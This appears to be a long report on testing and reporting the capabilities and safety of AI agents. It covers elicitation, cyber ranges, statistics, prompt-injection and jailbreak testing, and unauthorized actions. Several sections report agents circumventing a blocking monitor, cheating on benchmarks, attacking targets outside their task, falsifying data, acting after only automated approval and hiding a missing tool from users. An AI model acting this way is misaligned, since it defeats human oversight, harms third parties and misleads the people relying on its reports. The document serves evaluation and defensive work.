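A live product can also change during the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested ChatGPT agent through the ChatGPT website. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the affected tests fell below those of o3. Testers should record the version and check the trajectories for the expected tool calls, or they may mistake a fault in the product for a lack of ability.

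Test results without safeguards deserve more weight when assessing severe misuse, since a capable attacker will look for the weakest configuration. Results from the shipped product are a better guide to the risk of accidents.

#### The default or the most permissive setting

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it edits files or runs commands, but users can switch on automatic approval. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, also requires approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze agents can run in the background without approval when an event triggers them. Testing only the default setting would miss the riskiest use of either product.

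Testers should therefore run the severe scenarios in the most permissive setting that customers can choose. In tests of dots, the attackers included cases where the user had told the agent never to ask for permission. OpenAI revised its confirmation policy after early findings, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

The default setting still needs its own tests because an agent may try to get around its limits, and tests without those limits would not show this. When a second model blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent the decision in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. When it encountered a warning in its environment, such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a workaround in 64% of runs.

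#### Configurations that nobody uses

When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's hacking skills, it focused on results without web browsing because the challenges were public and the agent might have looked up the solutions. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but the actual product could always browse the web, and a real attacker would search for published techniques. OpenAI acknowledged that the results were probably a lower bound. A developer can largely avoid the problem by writing unpublished challenges and leaving the browser on.

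A related fault is to test the agent with instructions, tools or time limits that differ from the product's, and then report the result as if it applied to the product. The developer can easily catch this by using the inventory to compare each test's configuration with the one users have, and can then explain every difference.

### Covering scaffolds built by customers

A frontier developer can't test every agent that its customers build, but it can cover the main types. Staufer and colleagues note that almost all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can focus on a few models. The agents' tools are also fairly similar. Many business platforms update customer records, coding agents edit files and run commands, and browser agents click and type on websites.

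Because of this similarity, a developer can build one strong test scaffold for each group. Each scaffold should have the broadest permissions customers could plausibly grant and none of the safety instructions they might leave out. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, so testers can often connect simulated tools the same way customers connect real ones.

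It is unclear how well results transfer between scaffolds. OpenAI tested Astra with a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave. Astra followed none of them, either in the original test or when run as a dot. But it interacted with the board in 27% of the original runs and in none of the runs as a dot, where the confirmation policy restricts contact with outside agents. Since OpenAI built both scaffolds, their similar results are weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a customer's scaffold.

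### Reusing earlier results

Developers can reuse an alarming test result from an earlier model more safely than a reassuring one. If the earlier model reached a dangerous level of ability, the developer can assume that its successor has too and apply the stronger safeguards. If that assumption is wrong, the safeguards will at worst be stronger than necessary.

OpenAI did roughly this with dots. It carried over Astra's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and ran new tests for prompt injection and for staying within permissions. Reusing the cybersecurity rating is reasonable because Critical is the top level. In biology there is a level above High, and a dot has its own computer, longer runs and help from other agents, so reusing that rating assumes that these additions don't raise the model's ability to the next level. That may be true, but the developer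 should state the assumption and give evidence for it.

A reassuring result should transfer to a new agent only if the model's weights are the same, its affordances are no broader and its safeguards are no weaker. The test must also be the same. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It reran the older models on the new set because comparing the new agent with their published scores would have made it look much less capable than it was.

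New tools can change a model's test results even when its weights stay the same. When OpenAI compared the agent's factual accuracy with o3's, it gave o3 a browser, and o3 did better than its own system card had reported. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, an illustrative document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes quick tests before a model receives new tools. It calls for a full reassessment when the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances change materially.

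## Testing and reporting what the agent is able to do

Once a developer has chosen the configurations, it can measure what the agent is able to do in each. A capability test should find the best performance that a determined user or attacker could get from the agent. The score depends on the model, the scaffold, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, so two testers who make different choices can correctly report very different scores for the same model.

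### How testers build and run a capability test

Testers start with a task environment, which contains the computers, files and tools the agent will use and a way to check whether the agent succeeded. If the task is to repair a program, for instance, a script can run the repaired program on examples hidden from the agent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit runs its software tests. The testers connect the model to a scaffold and try it on a small practice set of tasks. During this stage, called elicitation, they choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures that have little to do with the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has limits on time and on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Afterwards, software and human reviewers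 look for cheating and check whether the limits were high enough. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The practice tasks have to be separate from the scored ones. If testers tuned the scaffold on the scored tasks, the result would partly measure how well they had fitted it to those tasks.

Many tests also need a human baseline, and the people who provide it differ in expertise. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of puzzle games, tested about 500 members of the public, so matching its human baseline does not show that an agent can match an expert.

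### Time horizons on long software tasks

METR summarizes its software results as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a human about one hour. A report that gives a time horizon without its success rate can therefore mislead readers by a factor of ten.

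A 10-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 10-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

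### Simulated network attacks

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a narrow skill. A cyber range is a simulated network where the agent must combine many such skills in one long attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete the range. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Step counts are useful because they distinguish an agent that fails at step 30 from one that fails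 at step 2.

The network had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A report should describe failures with the same care. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the equipment, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A report that gave only the score of zero could have led readers to conclude that the model lacked this skill.

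### Automated AI research

Developers also test whether an agent can do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could shorten the time available for safety work. The result can affect which safeguards a developer applies. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated at the High level for AI self-improvement.

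METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One task, which a program can score, was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Research also requires judgement, which is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests of public models. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

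A developer can also measure agents on its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, which a single average for "AI research" would hide. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

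### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

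| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Runs with better memory also cost less. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

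OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses both settings in its own products, so users of those products already had the stronger version of the model.

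ARC Prize defends using both scaffolds. It argues that the Standard one makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The higher score matters more in a report on severe risks because, under the Code of Practice, testers should match the tools that users and attackers will have. A developer that published only the lower score, 62.7%, would understate what its customers could do with the model.

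Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from a new harness. The improvement on the Standard harness is still large, but the published comparison overstated the model's contribution by including the effect of the new harness.

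### Refusals that look like inability

An agent can also fail a capability test because a safety filter blocks it. The research company SemiAnalysis tested agents on long professional tasks in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis said filters had lowered both scores. Astra came first when the three fields in which filters intervened were excluded.

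Because an attacker may get past a filter, developers often run dangerous-capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow requests without refusing. A report should state which version produced each score.

### Computing budget and number of attempts

AISI's tests show how much the token budget matters. In its set of narrow hacking challenges, AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

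On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The result is therefore a lower bound on the agent's ability, and a report on such a test should include scores at several token budgets. If the scores level off as the budget grows, that suggests an attacker wouldn't gain much by spending more. Scores that are still rising at the largest budget show that the testers stopped too early to find the agent's full ability.

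Testers also have to choose between counting every attempt and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Over 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

The same agent could score 5% when allowed one attempt at a task and 56% when allowed several. Publishing both figures is good practice because the higher one is relevant when an attacker can easily try again, and the lower one when a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

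Comparisons between companies often mix such choices. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, the missing nine could have moved its average to anywhere between 46% and 54%, a large uncertainty compared with a 5.5-point lead. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

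### How to count cheating

A scoring program can check only what its developers thought to check. An agent may find the hidden test cases and write a program that passes them without solving the problem. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in its usual scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

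| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

None of the three ways of scoring runs in which the agent cheated is clearly correct. Counting them as failures gives no credit for tasks the agent might have solved honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving them out removes all data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures the agent's ability to exploit the test environment rather than the ability the task was meant to test, although the ability to exploit the environment may be highly relevant to a hacking assessment.

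METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research. A developer in the same position should publish all three results, the number of cheating runs and the method used to find them. It should also publish the test instructions, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

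Repairing the environment and rerunning the affected tasks is better, but it takes time. The repaired task also differs slightly from the one earlier models attempted, so the developer may have to rerun those models as well.

### What ten runs can show

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to support a claim as precise as a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%.

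A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If p is the share of successes, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would appear in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in 20 runs).

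The new version is probably stronger, but the better evidence comes from the other range, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No previous model had completed that range.

A developer could fairly write, "With up to 100 million tokens per run, the agent completed a 32-step simulated attack on an undefended network in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 11% to 60%)." It could also write that the agent is able to complete the attack, because one genuine success shows this. It could not fairly write that the agent usually fails, because the true success rate may be above 50%.

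As in tests for rare harmful actions, a reassuring result needs more runs. An agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 26%, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Testers would need roughly 100 runs to narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either way. At up to 100 million tokens each, those runs could use 10 billion tokens for one model on one range. Samples are small because runs use so many tokens, which makes it more important to publish the interval. Even 100 runs would measure success only on this network, so testers need more ranges to learn how the agent would do on others.

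### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best agents succeed at nearly every task, so it can no longer measure how good they are. Saturated tests can also make unequal agents look alike. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that early benchmarks made GPT-5.5 look close to Mythos Preview partly because both models were near the maximum score. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability.

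In 2026, METR's software suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the others. METR later called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions greatly affect the results. In a study of its own statistical choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks. The estimate fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from a handful of research tasks at which this model was unusually good.

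METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. A reader who sees only the 12-hour figure would not know that it depends on mistakes in five-minute tasks.

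The best remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended ones. These take time to build, and few people can provide a human baseline for a task that lasts weeks. In the meantime, a developer can report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", instead of a precise estimate. It can also lower the token limit to keep models comparable, as AISI does, provided it states that the result understates the models' ability.

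A saturated test can show that an agent has reached a level of ability but cannot show that it remains below a higher one. A cautious developer with no harder test would assume that the agent has reached the next danger threshold, or find other evidence that it hasn't. That evidence can come from the agent's use inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on such evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

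### Flaws in the benchmarks

The benchmark flaws described above include scaffolds that erase an agent's memory, tests whose answers the agent can find, and too few hard tasks. Other researchers have questioned the estimates of how long humans take to complete tasks, which time horizons depend on.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. An agent therefore needs much less real progress to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. He recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the time horizons.

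METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because its baseliners know less about each task than a regular employee would and probably take longer. ErnestScribbler found the growth trend far more robust than the individual horizons, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A developer can therefore be more confident in using time horizons to show that a new model is ahead of its predecessor than to claim that the model handles 12-hour tasks.

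Some critics consider the whole approach misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that agents do much worse on the messy tasks of real work. OpenAI's internal figures support his argument, as its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. METR also acknowledges that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

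The criticism applies more to research and office work than to hacking. No one has to judge the quality of a break-in, because the agent either gets control of the server or doesn't. A developer could reasonably discount software benchmark results when estimating how much research an agent will automate, but it shouldn't apply the same discount to cyber range results. Those call for caution mainly because the ranges lack defenders.

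Checklists can catch some of these faults early. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions during its evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. For the test itself, a developer can run some simple checks before it trusts any score:

- A known correct solution passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.
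- The agent cannot reach the answers or the scoring code.
- Every tool works, and the agent keeps the memory it would have in the product.
- A person has read a sample of successful and failed trajectories.

### How developers report elicitation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for models from 2025 and found that three had reported some information.

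| Developer and model | Attempts and budget | Scaffold and tools | Helpful-only versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; best of five attempts in a virology test | Code editor and terminal; automatic summaries in one cyber test | Used in weapons-related tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Best of 12 attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Used "where relevant" |
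| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests | Scaffolds in cyber, AI research and deception tests | None listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An empty entry leaves readers unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers. OpenAI's "where relevant" is similarly unclear because its system card did not specify which tests used which technique. Google DeepMind was more precise about its AI research tests, distinguishing 43 runs of 45 minutes from 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, but an agent that needs an hour to solve a task could succeed only in the longer runs.

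### Facts that every capability score needs

The state laws require none of these details, and the Code of Practice asks for most of them only in the confidential Model Report. Publishing them in a system card is good practice. Without the following facts, a reader cannot interpret a capability score:

- the exact model version, and whether refusals or filters were active;
- the scaffold, its tools and memory, and the agent's instructions;
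- the limits on tokens and time, and the reasoning effort;
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with any exclusions;
- whether the score counts every attempt or the best of several;
- the scoring rule, the number of cheating runs and how they affected the score;
- who the human baseline represents, and whether testers measured or estimated it;
- the confidence interval, and how close the score is to the test's maximum;
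- the main differences between the test and real use, such as missing defenders.

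## Testing whether the agent stays within its bounds

A powerful agent can still be safe to use if it ignores hostile text, refuses harmful requests and keeps to its task. Testers check each of these behaviors differently.

| | Prompt injection | Harmful tasks | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The user's request is harmless, but a page, file or message contains hostile instructions | The user asks for something harmful that takes several steps | The task is legitimate, but a forbidden shortcut would help |
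| Measure | How often the agent does what the attacker wants | How often the agent takes a harmful step | How often the agent exceeds its authority, destroys something or misreports its work |
| Attacker's budget | Attempts per scenario, and whether the attacker can adapt | Rewordings, turns and hours spent on getting past refusals | No attacker; testers report the number of runs and the pressure on the agent |
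| Lost usefulness | Ordinary tasks that the agent fails or abandons | Harmless versions that the agent refuses | Unfinished tasks and needless requests for approval |

The state laws do not name any of these tests. Signatories to the voluntary EU Code of Practice have to attack the safeguards that a release decision depends on.

### Prompt injection

An injection score depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes tests of an earlier Anthropic model by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the success rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been:

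1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99

The measured rate is much lower, probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while attacks quickly succeed in others. A developer therefore can't work out the result of 100 attempts from the result of one.

A report should also give the share of attacks that succeed and the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that adapts its methods and gets 100 attempts per environment, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. If exactly one attempt succeeded in each environment, that share would be 1%, even though the attacker had hijacked the agent in every environment.

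In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra from 1,810 curated Gray Swan attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. With safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. OpenAI doesn't state whether safeguards were on in that test, so readers can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

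The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are comparable only if the attacks and safeguards were the same. A developer also can't assume that a result for Opus 5 holds for its successor, Opus 5.5.

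Reports should separate results by how the attack reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into the chat better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Only Anthropic had shown how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI has since done so for Astra.

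An agent that ignored all its e-mail would never fall for an injected message, so testers also have to measure how well it handles ordinary mail. In a test of dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra, OpenAI mixed 166 malicious e-mails with 334 harmless ones in each run. No attack succeeded. But OpenAI gives no figure for how well the dots handled the harmless messages, so readers can learn little about whether resisting attacks made the dots less useful.

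### Harmful tasks with many steps

To test refusals, testers ask for something harmful and record how far the agent gets. OpenAI builds some of its cyber tests from real customer sessions, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. Each run receives a score from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe). These averages describe the model's own behaviour, which is one layer of OpenAI's protection:

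| Cyber safety score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Agent tasks, invented | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Agent tasks, based on real sessions | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra did worse than its predecessor in chat and better on the realistic agent tasks, and a single average would not show this difference. The scores also aren't failure rates, since an average of 0.997 could come from three clearly disallowed runs in a thousand or from a larger number of borderline ones. A report should therefore include the number of runs in which the agent completed a seriously harmful step.

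A persistent user will rephrase a refused request or use a jailbreak. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks and tested models on it without production safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. In a harder test, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

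With safeguards on, OpenAI's systems blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity when Astra ran as a dot and 85% when it ran in the comparison scaffold. The protection seems to carry over between the two, but more than a tenth of the high-risk activity still got through in both.

These safeguards can block a lot of legitimate security work. Security staff often write a small working attack to check whether a weakness is real. Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. A customer learns much more from these two figures than from a refusal rate alone, because they can see who loses access to useful help and how to regain it.

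Anthropic's results show the same trade-off. The company reports that Claude Sonnet 5, used as a coding agent, refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 covers a wider range of misuse, with tests of coding agents, computer-use agents and autonomous influence operations.

### Unauthorized, destructive and deceptive actions

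An agent can cause harm even when its user and everything it reads are harmless. Testers look for this by giving the agent a legitimate task, an obstacle and a forbidden way to get around the obstacle. OpenAI ran the following tests without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command | The agent tries to get round the decision | 5% | 0% |
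| The environment shows a warning | The agent looks for a workaround | 64% | 19% |
| A hard hacking task, with an easier target outside it | The agent attacks the outside target | 55.4% | 0% |
| The search tool is missing | The agent doesn't admit this to the user | 77.8% | 1.6% |

The search figures come from a later version of that test. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned them, which makes the improvement more convincing.

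OpenAI's simulated workplaces cover a wider range of harm, and each task can be completed safely. Instructions on when to ask the user greatly reduced unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, as described earlier. They did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which occurred in 4.3% of runs without the instructions and 4.5% with them. A developer should report each kind of harm separately, because the overall rate can fall while the rate for one kind stays the same.

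Tests full of traps exaggerate how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work. To estimate the ordinary rate, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra produce that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as using a credential without permission, in 34 cases for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from its customers', so the figure is a better guide to risk in internal use than in customers' use.

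Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

The matching measure of usefulness is how much of the legitimate work the agent finishes. In the hacking test above, Astra left the outside target alone but solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. That rate is acceptable because OpenAI chose nearly impossible problems. With an easier task, a low completion rate might mean the agent stayed within bounds by doing very little. OpenAI suspects something like this happened in one of its tests of dots. The dots given a simulated year to work looked for workarounds slightly less often, but they also spent less time on their tasks.

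### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In July 2026, AISI tested agents on a simulated network and gave them live internet access to download tools. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but, as OpenAI explains, did not specify how they could and couldn't use the open internet. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

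The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that these actions affected real people and organizations, though AISI knows of no real-world harm. OpenAI attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because one run can contain several actions, it is better to calculate the rate per run, which is about 8% (95% interval 4.5% to 14%). This figure combines models that behaved quite differently.

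According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of the objective it had received. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up did make the incidents possible, but customers also run agents with internet access and vague instructions, so this persistence matters outside a laboratory too. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after such incidents.

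AISI then built a test in which everything was simulated, including the internet. The agents faced a hard cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

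A clearer instruction therefore made the behaviour about 30 times rarer. A report that gave only the 0.4% would mislead customers whose own instructions don't mention the internet. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, so asking for permission does not show that the agent will wait to receive it.

On 28 September, UK AISI announced that, in simulations, Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting harmful code in software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with cyber classifiers turned off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

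This is the opposite of the ranking in OpenAI's own hacking test, where Sol attacked the outside target in more than half of runs and Astra never did. Both results can be true because the tests present different temptations, but a developer that published only one of them would mislead readers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for this. The announcement compared how often the models went beyond an authorized target, 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and left out the less favourable independent findings. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, but its criticism is fair, although OpenAI did include AISI's early results in the system card.

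### What a clean result shows

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. So the result is compatible with both a perfect agent and one that fails once in every hundred runs. At that failure rate, a million customer tasks would produce 10,000 failures.

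The same formula gives bounds for some of the clean results already reported:

| Clean result | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser injection | 129 scenarios | 2.3% |
| Dots, misleading notifications | 151 tasks | 2.0% |
| Dots, explicit changes of permission | 17 cases | 16% |
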